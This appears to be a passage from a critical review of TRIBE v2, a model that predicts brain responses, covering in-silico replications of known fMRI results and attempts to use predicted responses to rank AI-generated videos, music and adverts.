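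$$c_v = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A}\hat{y}_v(i) - \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{j \in B}\hat{y}_v(j),$$

where $\hat{y}_v(i)$ is the predicted response to stimulus $i$, and $A$ and $B$ are the two conditions, such as faces and all other pictures. They then compare the resulting map with the one measured in people. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) promotes the model as a way to test theories "without requiring human subjects", so its record on experiments with known answers matters.

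### Faces, places and sentences

d'Ascoli and colleagues repeated several experiments from Individual Brain Charting, a dataset in which the same participants completed a large battery of classic tasks in the scanner. For the visual experiments, they showed TRIBE v2 each picture for one second, every eight seconds, and used its output layer for an unseen subject. They took the prediction five seconds after each picture appeared, when the response peaks, and subtracted the average for the other categories.

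| Contrast | Known result that the predictions reproduced |
|---|---|
| Faces against other pictures | Fusiform face area |
| Places against other pictures | Parahippocampal place area |
| Bodies against other pictures | Extrastriate body area |
| Written characters against other pictures | Visual word form area |
| Speech against other sounds | Auditory association cortex, and more weakly the superior temporal sulcus and Broca's area |
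| Sentences about emotional against physical pain | Temporo-parietal junction and middle temporal gyrus |
| Sentences against word lists | Left hemisphere more than right, and the temporo-parietal junction |
| Complex against simple sentences | Left hemisphere more than right, and Broca's area |

The team also averaged each map within 360 parcels and correlated the predicted values with the measured ones. They report a significant correlation for the visual contrasts but don't explain how they tested its significance. Neighbouring parcels tend to respond alike, so the 360 values are far from independent, and a standard test would overstate the correlation's significance. For language, d'Ascoli and colleagues describe the agreement as qualitative. The weakest results they mention are for the superior temporal sulcus and Broca's area in the speech contrasts.

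The language experiments also differed from the originals. One original used a film that the team couldn't download, so they compared segments with and without speech from the Algonauts videos instead. TRIBE v2 trained on that dataset, so it may have learned from recorded responses to the same segments. Other originals used written French sentences, which the team translated into English and converted to audio with a speech generator. The predicted response to a sentence therefore starts in primary auditory cortex, unlike a reader's. Subtracting one condition from the other removes most of this difference, because the model received both as speech. The contrasts still appeared after the switch from written French to spoken English, which counts in the model's favour. But nobody measured responses to the synthetic voice, so the experiments don't test predictions for generated speech.

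### No map of visual position or pitch

*An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (Strawa, 2026) tested effects that d'Ascoli and colleagues had left out. In people, stimuli in each half of the visual field activate early visual cortex in the opposite hemisphere, and neighbouring positions activate neighbouring patches of cortex. Primary auditory cortex has a similar map for pitch.

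TRIBE v2 averages its video features over the whole frame, so there was good reason to expect it to lack the visual map. The outcome wasn't certain, though, because the features themselves can carry some information about location.

Strawa used the standard stimuli for mapping these areas: flickering checkerboards on one side of the screen, rotating wedges, expanding rings, moving and static dots, and tones from 175 Hz to 5.6 kHz. To check that the analysis could find a map, Strawa first ran it on two artificial models, one with realistic maps built in and one without. TRIBE v2 always gives the same output for the same input, so there was no random variation between trials to test against. Strawa instead rotated each predicted map around the cortical surface many times and checked whether the original position fitted the known anatomy better than the rotated ones.

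| Test | Artificial model with maps | Artificial model without maps | TRIBE v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for the opposite side of the visual field, in standard deviations | 2.73 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with the known map of visual angle | 0.997 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Points that prefer the correct side | 100% | 52–57% | 61% |
| Spread of preferred pitch, in octaves | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.14 |
| Correlation of preferred pitch with position in primary auditory cortex | −0.99 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
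| Preference for moving over static dots in motion area MT+, in standard deviations | 3.95 | 3.90 | 4.31 |

(Both artificial models had a motion response built in. A real pitch map would give a negative correlation in the fifth row.)

TRIBE v2 showed no significant preference for the opposite side of the visual field and no map of visual angle. Both results held when Strawa removed the soundtrack or changed the assumed screen size, and the map was also missing with narrower and wider wedges.

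The results for distance from the centre of view were less clear. With the original rings, the predictions didn't match the known map (a correlation of −0.13), but with three other sets of rings they did (0.44 to 0.76). A real map shouldn't depend so much on how the rings are drawn. Strawa therefore suspects that the model responds to some overall property of the image that changes with the rings, though a weak true signal is still possible. The predicted responses also rose and fell in time with the rotating wedge, which is hard to explain if averaging removes all information about position.

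The missing pitch map is more surprising, since TRIBE v2 doesn't average its audio features over frequency. Tones adjusted to sound equally loud gave the same result. The cause could be the audio network, the way TRIBE v2 combines features over time, or the training audio, which was mostly speech and film soundtracks. Primary auditory cortex has only about 45 points at the model's resolution, which makes a gradient harder to detect, but that doesn't explain why nearly all the points prefer the same pitch.

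The motion experiment replicated well. MT+ covers 0.42% of the cortex but contained 22% of the points whose predicted preference for moving dots was in the top 1%. That share fell to 10.7% when Strawa removed the silent audio track from the clips. A viewer would notice no difference between a silent soundtrack and none, so anyone comparing videos with TRIBE v2 should handle their soundtracks the same way.

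Strawa concludes that the model is suitable for experiments about what a stimulus contains, but not for those that depend on where something appears or on its pitch. The audit didn't test whether averaging causes the visual failure. Testing that would require retraining the model without averaging. If averaging is the cause, more training data won't help. TRIBE v2 would also predict much the same response in early visual cortex to a picture and its mirror image, but the measured responses would differ.

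### Bubble charts and surface charts

Data charts are further from TRIBE v2's training material than photographs of faces. In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026) repeated part of an experiment by Walden and colleagues, who had scanned 20 people answering questions about charts. Some charts showed the data as bubbles, and others as a three-dimensional surface resembling terrain. Nasirzadeh Orang and While turned each chart into a three-second silent video, predicted the response to 60 matched pairs in colour and 60 in grey, and subtracted the bubble response from the surface response. A positive value in the table means the predicted response was stronger for surface charts.

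| Charts | Region | Stronger response in people | Predicted difference | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Left superior lateral occipital | Surface | +0.056 | Yes |
| Colour | Right fusiform | Surface | +0.041 | Yes |
| Colour | Left fusiform | Surface | +0.019 | Yes |
| Colour | Left inferior lateral occipital | Surface | −0.030 | No |
| Colour | Left superior parietal | Bubble | +0.038 | No |
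| Colour | Left middle frontal | Bubble | −0.011 | Yes |
| Colour | Right anterior cingulate | Bubble | −0.017 | Yes |
| Colour | Right middle precentral | Bubble | −0.021 | Yes |
| Colour | Left occipital pole | Bubble | −0.087 | Yes |
| Grey | Left superior lateral occipital | Surface | +0.142 | Yes |
| Grey | Right fusiform | Surface | +0.095 | Yes |
| Grey | Left middle frontal | Surface | +0.012 | Yes |
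| Grey | Right superior frontal | Surface | −0.011 | No |
| Grey | Right cuneus | Bubble | −0.049 | Yes |

The direction matched in 11 of 14 cases. Chance alone would produce at least 11 matches about 3% of the time if the cases were independent, and more often if neighbouring regions tend to be right or wrong together. So the result is encouraging but fairly weak.

Nasirzadeh Orang and While describe the agreement as concentrated in visual regions. Seven of the eight visual regions matched in direction, as did four of the other six, so the contrast in direction is slight. The contrast in the size of the predicted differences is larger. Outside visual cortex, no predicted difference exceeded 0.038, while predictions for an ordinary video with sound mostly ranged from −0.35 to 0.54. The confidence intervals exclude zero even for the smallest differences, but they reflect only how much the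 prediction varied between pairs of charts, not how far the model's predictions are from real responses.

The frontal regions are also a poor test because the participants were answering questions, while the model received only the charts. This difference is a less convincing explanation for the mismatch in the left superior parietal region, which helps to process spatial layout. The model predicted a stronger response there to surface charts, in both colour and grey, but the experiment with colour charts found the opposite. The loss of position information that Strawa documented might be responsible, though neither study tested this.

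Only the direction of each effect could be compared, because the original study reported z-scores, which depend on how much people differ from one another, while TRIBE v2 predicts a single response for everyone. The comparison also covered only regions where Walden and colleagues found a difference, so it doesn't test whether the model predicts large differences where people show none.

### Images synthesized from TRIBE v2

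Both of those studies started from stimuli that researchers had designed. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* instead began with an arbitrary pattern and adjusted it in 3,000 steps to maximize

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{v \in R}\hat{y}_v - \frac{1}{|\bar{R}|}\sum_{v \in \bar{R}}\hat{y}_v - \lambda\|S\|^2.$$

Here $R$ is the target region, $\bar{R}$ is the rest of the cortex, and $S$ describes the image as a sum of waves. The second term penalizes images that activate the whole cortex, and the last term penalizes extreme patterns. The search used no image generator, so any face in the result had to come from the encoding model and its video network, not from a generator's tendency to produce faces.

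The study generated five images for each of seven regions. Those for V1, the first visual area in the cortex, were dense fields of small edges, and the patterns grew larger and more organized through V2, V3 and V4. Images for the face area contained eyes, noses and mouths. Those for the motion area had streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, although every image was still. Images for the place area contained only sets of straight lines, which the study does not interpret as scenes.

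These results fit the known preferences of most of the regions, but the evidence is partly subjective. No independent observers tried to match the images to regions without knowing the targets, and the study replaced one of the five face-area images with the clearest face its method had produced. Neighbouring areas were also hard to separate. The image made for V3 had a higher predicted response in V4 (0.251) than in V3 (0.179).

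Strawa tested V1 too. TRIBE v2 reproduces the area's preference for fine edges but not its map of the visual field, so a model that recovers one well-known property of a region may not recover the others.

The predicted response sizes are less believable than the predicted preferences. The best face-area image had a predicted response of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a real face and 0.039 for a line drawing of one. The ratio is rough because it relies on only one photograph, and nobody scanned people looking at these images. When researchers scanned people viewing images optimized with NeuroGen, those images activated the face area no more than the best photographs did.

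### What a matching contrast can show

Locating the areas that respond to faces, places, bodies and words is among the easiest results to reproduce, because the effects are large and the contrast averages over many pictures. Pinho et al. (2021) confirmed that the Individual Brain Charting maps reproduce those from earlier, larger datasets. They could also predict the contrasts of one task from those of other tasks. Maps from different experiments evidently share many features, and a predicted map could correlate with the right measured map partly because of them. A simple check would be to correlate the predicted face map with the measured maps for faces, places, bodies and words, and see how much better it fits the measured face map than the others.

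A model can also predict the right contrast for the wrong reason. In *From Activation to Specificity*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a different encoding model and 260 visual concepts. For each concept, they generated pictures that contained it, then edited the pictures to remove it, changing as little else as possible. Earlier methods would have linked a region to a concept if its predicted response was strong, but over 70% of the regions chosen this way were not specific to the concept. Their predicted responses were about as strong for the edited pictures or for related ones, presumably because of a background, colour or object that usually accompanies the concept. The test is strict because it compares each picture with whichever of its edited versions has the strongest predicted response. Areas for faces, bodies, places and words passed, which again suggests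 that these are the easy cases.

The choice of experiments also affects how well the model appears to do. d'Ascoli and colleagues repeated only some of the tasks in the dataset, and Strawa tested visual position because the model's design gave a reason to expect it to fail. Neither selection shows how often the model would succeed on other experiments. The dataset's latest release, *Individual Brain Charting* (2026), includes separate contrast maps for each participant. Researchers could use it to test the model on every task whose stimuli it accepts, fixing the list in advance. They could then compare how well the model's predictions match the group's results with how well one participant's map matches the others'.

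A model that predicts every contrast correctly may still be unable to rank two items of the same kind reliably. Suppose that faces evoke a response 2 units higher on average than other pictures do, and that the prediction for each picture has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. With 60 pictures in each category, the errors mostly cancel, and the predicted contrast is typically off by only 0.18. But if the true responses to two faces differ by 0.3, the model will rank them correctly only 58% of the time.

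Ranking items within a category needs a separate test, which TRIBE v2's in-silico experiments don't include. Tuckute and colleagues found that such ranking is possible to some degree with ordinary sentences. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026), one of the few tests of TRIBE v2 on items of a single kind, used behaviour instead of brain recordings. It found that the overall strength of the predicted response didn't predict which moments of a video people replayed.

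## Using predicted brain responses to judge AI-generated content

Someone with twenty AI-generated versions of an advert could run each one through an encoding model and keep the one with the strongest predicted response. The model would then be an evaluator, which scores or ranks AI outputs or rewards a generator during training. This is much cheaper than scanning people, but it is useful only if stronger predicted responses correlate with something people do or feel, such as remembering the advert. Encoding scores don't test for that correlation, because they measure how accurately the model predicts brain responses.

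### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator has to rank similar items correctly. If its scores and the human outcome follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, the chance that it puts a random pair of items in the right order is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

An evaluator whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the true effects of videos picks the better of two videos about 70% of the time. This falls to about 60% at a correlation of 0.3 and 52% at 0.06. Versions of one advert differ less in their true effects than a varied collection of videos does, so a correlation measured on the collection will usually overstate how well the evaluator ranks the versions.

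Scores for different items also need a common scale. Z-scoring removes differences in average response between sessions, and correlation is unaffected by errors in the overall level. A model could therefore score well on each of two films and still wrongly predict which one produces the higher average response.

The problem is smaller for short clips. D'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 on sessions that averaged between 7 and 12 minutes, long enough to contain many clips of a few seconds. Z-scoring keeps the differences between clips in the same session, and a correlation across the session partly reflects them. But that correlation gives little support for ranking ten-minute videos by their average predicted response.

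The readout, the rule that turns a predicted brain response into one number, must be linked to a human outcome. More activity isn't necessarily better, since awkward sentences activate the language network more than easy ones. The resulting score should also outperform measures that don't require predicting brain responses, such as loudness or the video features that the encoding model uses. It must also stay reliable when used to search for high-scoring content, because the search favours items whose responses the model overestimates.

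The reliability of these predictions also depends on the content. TRIBE lost a third of its accuracy on unfamiliar films. Strawa found no map of visual position in TRIBE v2, so TRIBE v2 is a poor choice for comparing two layouts of the same poster.

### What a predicted response can add

TRIBE v2 computes its prediction entirely from the video, sound and words it receives. Let $X$ be the item, $F$ its features, $\hat{Y}$ the predicted response and $H$ a human outcome, such as how many viewers remember the item. Then

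$$I(H;\hat{Y}) \le I(H;F) \le I(H;X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The predicted response therefore can't contain any information about the outcome that the features lack. A measured response can, because it also depends on the person in the scanner.

A predicted response may still help by giving the features useful weights. A few hundred rated videos are too few to work out the best use of thousands of features, and an encoding model has already learned from hundreds of hours of brain recordings which features matter to the brain. Suppose for simplicity that the model is linear, so $\hat{y} = Bf$. Predicting the outcome from $\hat{y}$ with weights $v$ is the same as predicting it from $f$ with weights $w = B^\top v$. If $B^\top B$ is invertible, the smallest ridge penalty for a given $w$ is

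$$\lambda\|v\|^2 = \lambda\, w^\top (B^\top B)^{-1} w.$$

The more a combination of features changes the predicted brain response, the smaller its penalty. This helps if the outcome depends on the lightly penalized combinations and hurts if it depends on others.

*Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior* (Rodrigues, 2026) tested this on memorability, the probability that people later recognize a short clip. Rodrigues used ridge regression to predict human recognition scores from two public collections, Memento10k and VideoMem. One set of predictions used TRIBE v2's predicted brain response, averaged over time, and the other used features of V-JEPA 2, TRIBE v2's video network. The table gives the rank correlations with the human scores.

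| Fitted on | Tested on | Predicted brain response | Video features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memento10k | Other Memento10k clips | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| VideoMem | Other VideoMem clips | 0.415 | 0.368 |
| Memento10k | VideoMem | 0.377 | 0.301 |
| VideoMem | Memento10k | 0.139 | 0.450 |

Rodrigues had planned to test whether the predicted response would outperform the video features by at least 0.02 on Memento10k, but it performed worse than they did. It outperformed them on VideoMem in all ten random splits of the clips, but that finding was unplanned. The practical difference is small within each collection. If the scores are roughly normal, the predicted response would order a random pair of clips correctly about 69% of the time on Memento10k, compared with 71% for the video features, and about 64% of the time on VideoMem, compared with 63%.

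Compressing the video features doesn't alone explain the advantage on VideoMem. When Rodrigues compressed them or regularized them more heavily, the correlation in the third row rose only to 0.325, still below 0.377. But TRIBE v2 also passes its features through a nonlinear transformer, which could help even without brain data. Repeating the test with an untrained transformer would help separate the effect of the transformer from the effect of training on brain data.

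The results also give little evidence that information about memorability is concentrated in particular brain regions. On Memento10k, all 148 regions carried some information beyond the prediction from video features. The average correlation was 0.179 in visual and temporal regions linked to memorability and 0.171 elsewhere.

### Predicting which moments people replay

For many popular videos, YouTube publishes a 100-value "most replayed" curve that shows which parts viewers return to. In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, Barada Sahu and Shivesh Pandey compared these curves with predicted brain responses for 48 videos. They call the model TRIBE and describe it as the Algonauts winner, but they ran Meta's released TRIBE v2, which predicts an average person's response.

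They analysed the first 60 seconds of each video. For each second $t$, they combined the predictions $P_{t,v}$ at all $V = 20{,}484$ points on the cortex into one number:

$$e_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} P_{t,v}^2}.$$

This readout ignores sign, so a strong predicted decrease counts as much as an increase. People often replay the opening of a video whatever it contains, so Sahu and Pandey removed a quadratic time trend from both the readout and the replay data before correlating them.

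| Signal | Average correlation with replay |
|---|---|
| Predicted brain response | 0.058 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.15) |
| Loudness | 0.040 |
| Motion | −0.061 |

The interval for the predicted response includes zero, and the difference from loudness was not significant (p = 0.74). By the formula above, a predictor with a correlation of 0.058 would put two moments in the right order 52% of the time, and even one with a correlation of 0.15 would do so only 55% of the time. Sahu and Pandey also tried five brain networks and three regions involved in value and salience, but none gave a correlation above 0.09.

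Forty-eight videos are too few to rule out a true correlation of 0.1. Noise in the replay curves is a less likely explanation for the result. The odd- and even-numbered values on a curve agreed well (typical reliability 0.82), which implies a ceiling of about 0.9 on the correlation. This ceiling may be too high, because neighbouring values on a smooth curve are similar even if the whole curve is unreliable, but the measured correlation is far below any plausible ceiling.

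A trained readout scored much higher, but no higher than a baseline that ignored the brain predictions. Sahu and Pandey compressed the predicted responses to 100 numbers per second, fitted a ridge regression to the replay curves of all but one video, and tested it on the remaining one. The average correlation was 0.47. Using the average replay curve of the other videos as the prediction also gave 0.47. Replay curves have a similar shape across videos, and the quadratic had removed only part of that shape.

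Correcting for position with a more flexible curve lowered the correlation to 0.14. The readout's predictions then matched the replay curves of unrelated videos just as well (0.15), so it had learned where in a video people typically replay and nothing specific to each video. An earlier pilot with only music videos was misleading for a similar reason, as its correlations of 0.3 to 0.8 were calculated before any correction for position.

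The same test on TRIBE v2's video features gave a correlation of 0.12 with a video's own curve and 0.05 with other videos' curves (p = 0.06). With a separate extraction of the features, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.00 (p = 0.004). Sahu and Pandey suggest that predicting brain responses from the features loses a weak signal specific to each video. Such a loss is consistent with the information argument, but the evidence is borderline, and they did not directly test whether the features outperformed the predicted responses.

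The predictions didn't rank whole videos by popularity either. The average predicted response had a rank correlation of −0.09 with views and −0.14 with likes, and neither was significant. This is a weaker test than the one on moments, because with 48 videos only a correlation beyond about 0.28 would have been significant, and views also depend on things like promotion and the performer's fame. The videos ranged from 80,000 to 9 billion views, with a median of 13 million, so the sample contained no clearly unsuccessful videos. A sample that included some might give a different result.

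The released model is also limited to the surface of the cortex. It leaves out the nucleus accumbens, a reward region deep in the brain whose activity is used in some of the best-known forecasts from brain data.

### What measured brain activity can forecast

Measured brain activity has a better record than predicted activity. Sahu and Pandey cite two fMRI studies in which activity in the nucleus accumbens and related reward regions helped to forecast the popularity of songs (Berns and Moore, 2012) and the success of crowdfunding projects (Genevsky and colleagues, 2017) among the wider public. Scholz and colleagues (2017) linked activity in reward and medial prefrontal regions to how widely people shared *New York Times* articles. *ViASNet* (2026), a study of attention to video adverts, lists several experiments in which measured EEG helped to predict people's preferences for film trailers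 and the films' commercial success.

These studies make it reasonable to look for similar information in predicted responses, but those responses probably contain less of it. Even the full TRIBE v2 predicts activity below the cortex poorly, scoring two to three times lower there than in the cortex. It also predicts an average response, so its output can't show whether a particular group of viewers was bored. d'Ascoli and colleagues note that it treats the brain as a passive observer and doesn't model behaviour.

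Most of the earlier forecasts compared whole items, while the main YouTube test compared moments within a video, so the results don't contradict each other. The closest precedent, Dmochowski and colleagues (2014), found that audiences' preferences tracked how consistent brain responses were across viewers over time. TRIBE v2's public version can't reproduce this measure because it predicts only an average viewer's response.

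Sahu and Pandey therefore fitted their own encoding models to recordings from the four Algonauts participants. The models predicted responses to held-out episodes of *Friends* with a correlation of about 0.15, and to films with about 0.10. Agreement between the four predicted responses was almost uncorrelated with replay (−0.04). But real viewers' responses probably agree more when a scene holds everyone's attention, and the models' predictions don't depend on whether a viewer is paying attention, so the test may have missed what made the original measure work.

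An EEG study of AI errors shows that results can depend heavily on the individual. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, recorded EEG from 27 people as they checked a small AI model's descriptions of photographs. Each person saw a photograph, read a sentence about it one word at a time, and judged whether the two matched. The 120 trials included both accurate sentences and sentences with an error, such as a wrong object or number. People judged 84% of the trials correctly.

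The team then trained classifiers to detect the errors from EEG and tested them on people left out of training. The scores below are the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen error as more likely to be an error than a randomly chosen piece of accurate text, so 0.5 is chance. Each range covers three types of classifier.

| Comparison | Single words | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
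| Errors that readers noticed, against accurate text | 0.80–0.86 | 0.85–0.98 |
| Errors that readers missed, against accurate text | 0.50–0.52 | 0.54–0.57 |

The EEG showed whether the reader had noticed an error, but gave almost no indication of errors the reader missed. The values in the second row may be somewhat low because there were fewer missed errors to learn from. Those in the first row may be higher than they would be in ordinary reading, because participants were searching for errors and had to report them. Their answers already showed which errors they had noticed, so EEG would be most useful when readers can't be stopped and asked.

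An encoding model that receives only a photograph and a sentence must predict the same response whether or not the reader notices an error. At best, it could learn which errors people usually notice, and nobody appears to have tested whether an encoding model can do that.

### Memorable videos and perceived similarity

The strongest evidence for using predicted responses as an evaluator comes from a system that generates memorable videos. Dang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Remembering*, started with human recognition scores for 1,485 VideoMem videos. They ran the videos through TRIBE v2 and averaged each predicted response over time and within patches of cortex. They then fitted a linear readout,

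$$m(V) = w^\top r_V + b,$$

where $r_V$ holds the averages for video $V$, and $w$ and $b$ are the fitted weights and constant. On 297 held-out videos, the score had a rank correlation of 0.637 with human memorability.

That is well above the 0.415 that Rodrigues found on the same collection, but Dang and colleagues used a different sample. They drew up to 200 videos from each band of memorability scores, which gave them more videos at the extremes. A wider spread of scores usually raises a correlation.

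Their system, MemCrafter, uses this score to improve a prompt. It generates a video, and a language model rewrites the prompt using the score and each brain region's contribution to it. A second AI model checks that the video still shows what the user asked for. After 20 rounds, MemCrafter keeps the video with the best combined score for memorability and fit to the request. The team compared it with other systems on 100 prompts, using both its own score and a separate memorability predictor that had no role in the search.

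| System | Score MemCrafter optimizes | Separate predictor |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2.5, original prompt | 0.759 | 0.847 |
| LTX-2.5, prompt rewritten once to be memorable | 0.794 | 0.849 |
| Seedance-2.5, asked for a memorable video | 0.848 | 0.859 |
| MemCrafter, using LTX-2.5 | 0.908 | 0.871 |

MemCrafter's own score rose by 0.149 over the original prompts, while the separate predictor's score rose by 0.024. The two scales may not be comparable, but we would expect this gap if part of the gain came from exploiting errors in MemCrafter's score.

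Dang and colleagues also tested the videos on people, which is rare for a generator guided by predicted brain responses. Thirty participants watched a stream of videos and pressed a key whenever they recognized one. They recognized 85.00% of MemCrafter's videos on the second showing and 77.14% of Seedance-2.5's, a statistically significant difference. The team does not report how often participants "recognized" videos they had not seen before, so it is hard to rule out that some videos merely looked familiar.

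The experiment is good evidence that the whole system works, but it can't show that the predicted brain responses were responsible. The two sets of videos came from different generators, and MemCrafter had 20 attempts at each prompt. The team didn't test a version that replaced the predicted responses with plain video features. On VideoMem, Rodrigues found only a small difference between the two kinds of input, so such a version might do nearly as well. MemCrafter's analysis also linked higher predicted memorability to close-ups and sudden motion, which a prompt writer could add without a brain model.

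Predicted responses can also help judge how similar two images look, which matters when a generated image should resemble a reference. In *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) used judgments from the eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset, who had each arranged the same 100 photographs inside a circle, with similar ones closer together. The team tested whether photographs that a person placed close together also evoked similar brain responses, measured or predicted.

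They also tested DreamSim, an existing model of how similar people in general find two images. For each participant, they made a personal version of DreamSim by adjusting its weights to fit that person's judgments. They then fine-tuned the participant's encoding model so that its predicted responses reflected the similarities from either the original DreamSim or the personal version.

| Source of the similarities | Correlation with the person's own judgments |
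|---|---|
| Measured fMRI | 0.146 |
| Encoding model | 0.192 |
| DreamSim | 0.245 |
| Encoding model fine-tuned with DreamSim | 0.287 |
| DreamSim adjusted to the person | 0.314 |
| Encoding model fine-tuned with adjusted DreamSim | 0.377 |

The encoding model matched people's judgments better than their own fMRI did, probably because its predictions contain less noise. Before fine-tuning, however, it did worse than DreamSim, which needs no brain data. The last two rows favour encoding models more. After fine-tuning, the encoding model outperformed the adjusted DreamSim that had guided it, so what it learned from brain recordings may have helped.

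Fine-tuning with the adjusted DreamSim also lowered the encoding model's accuracy at predicting voxel responses by about 9%. Making an evaluator agree with people may therefore make it a less accurate model of the brain. The images were all ordinary photographs, and the task was to judge similarity, so the study doesn't test whether such a model can identify the better of two AI-generated images.

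### Scoring music and adverts without human data

Other projects score AI-generated content without checking the scores against human data. In *Neurological Plausibility of AI-Generated Music for Commercial Environments*, Shaad Sufi, a co-founder of the AI music company Wubble, generated five instrumental tracks for shops and ran them through TRIBE v2. The average predicted response across the cortex ranged from 0.007 for slow, sparse ambient music to 0.040 for fast, bright pop. Sufi suggests using such predictions to screen music before testing it on listeners.

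The study recorded no brain responses, ratings or purchases. It used only one track per prompt, so a second track from the same prompt might rank differently. Tempo, density and mood all changed together, so their effects can't be separated. The gap between the top and bottom tracks was only 0.033, much smaller than the swings that Nasirzadeh Orang and While reported within one ordinary video. Averages vary less than individual predictions, so a small gap could still be real, but nobody knows whether a listener would notice a corresponding difference.

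Some of the values are also easy to misread. In A5, a region that processes complex sounds, the predicted response was negative for four of the five tracks. If the predictions are on the same scale as z-scored recordings, zero is the average response during the training material, which was full of speech. A negative value would then mean a weaker response than to a typical film or podcast, not that music suppresses the region. Sufi acknowledges that the units are arbitrary.

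Developers have built similar tools for adverts. *TRIBE v2 — Creative Neural Scoring* scored one advert 27.1 out of 100 overall, 45.2 for emotion, 29.0 for memorability and 23.7 for attention. *Ad Brain Scorer* converts TRIBE v2's predictions into seven scores for "cognitive dimensions relevant to advertising effectiveness". addBrains offers second-by-second predictions in the same format as TRIBE v2's and advises clients how often to show an advert before the brain "stops responding".

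The example on addBrains' website illustrates the problems. It labels an advert "frontoparietal dominant" because that network's average is −0.021, compared with −0.023 for the next network. It also reports a sharp drop in response three seconds in, but the documentation for Brain Encoding Response Generator, a software package that includes TRIBE v2, warns against matching each second of the prediction to the same second of the stimulus, because the fMRI response is delayed and blurred. The advice on repeat showings is even harder to justify from predicted responses alone. A model that receives only the advert predicts the same response to the tenth showing as to the first, so any limit on showings requires a separate assumption about how people tire of adverts.

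None of these services appears to have published a test of its scores against sales, clicks, recall or viewers' ratings. NeuroPeer's *Technical Manifesto*, which describes another tool built on TRIBE v2, cites the model's correlation of about 0.4 with group brain responses. That figure measures how well TRIBE v2 predicts scans, not how well NeuroPeer's scores predict what viewers do.

Advertisers can also predict directly whether an advert will convert. *Half of Kroger's Meta and DV360 spend went to low-converting ads* (Rijo, 2026) describes a model from the advertising company Vidmob that sorted 1,934 adverts for the supermarket chain Kroger into high and low converters. Its accuracy on unseen data was 81%. Kroger still planned a test in the market, because the adverts that converted well may have had better placements or offers. A score based on predicted brain responses would need to perform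 at least as well as this kind of model to be worth using.

TRIBE v2's licence is a further obstacle for companies. Meta released the weights and code on 26 March 2026 under a Creative Commons licence that excludes commercial use. The model's download page first labelled the licence as a version that allows commercial use, but Meta corrected this the next day. The Keyword, a marketing news site, noted soon after the release that Meta had not presented TRIBE v2 as an advertising tool. A company would probably need separate permission from Meta to sell scores computed with the model, but academic researchers are free to test whether those scores predict anything about viewers.
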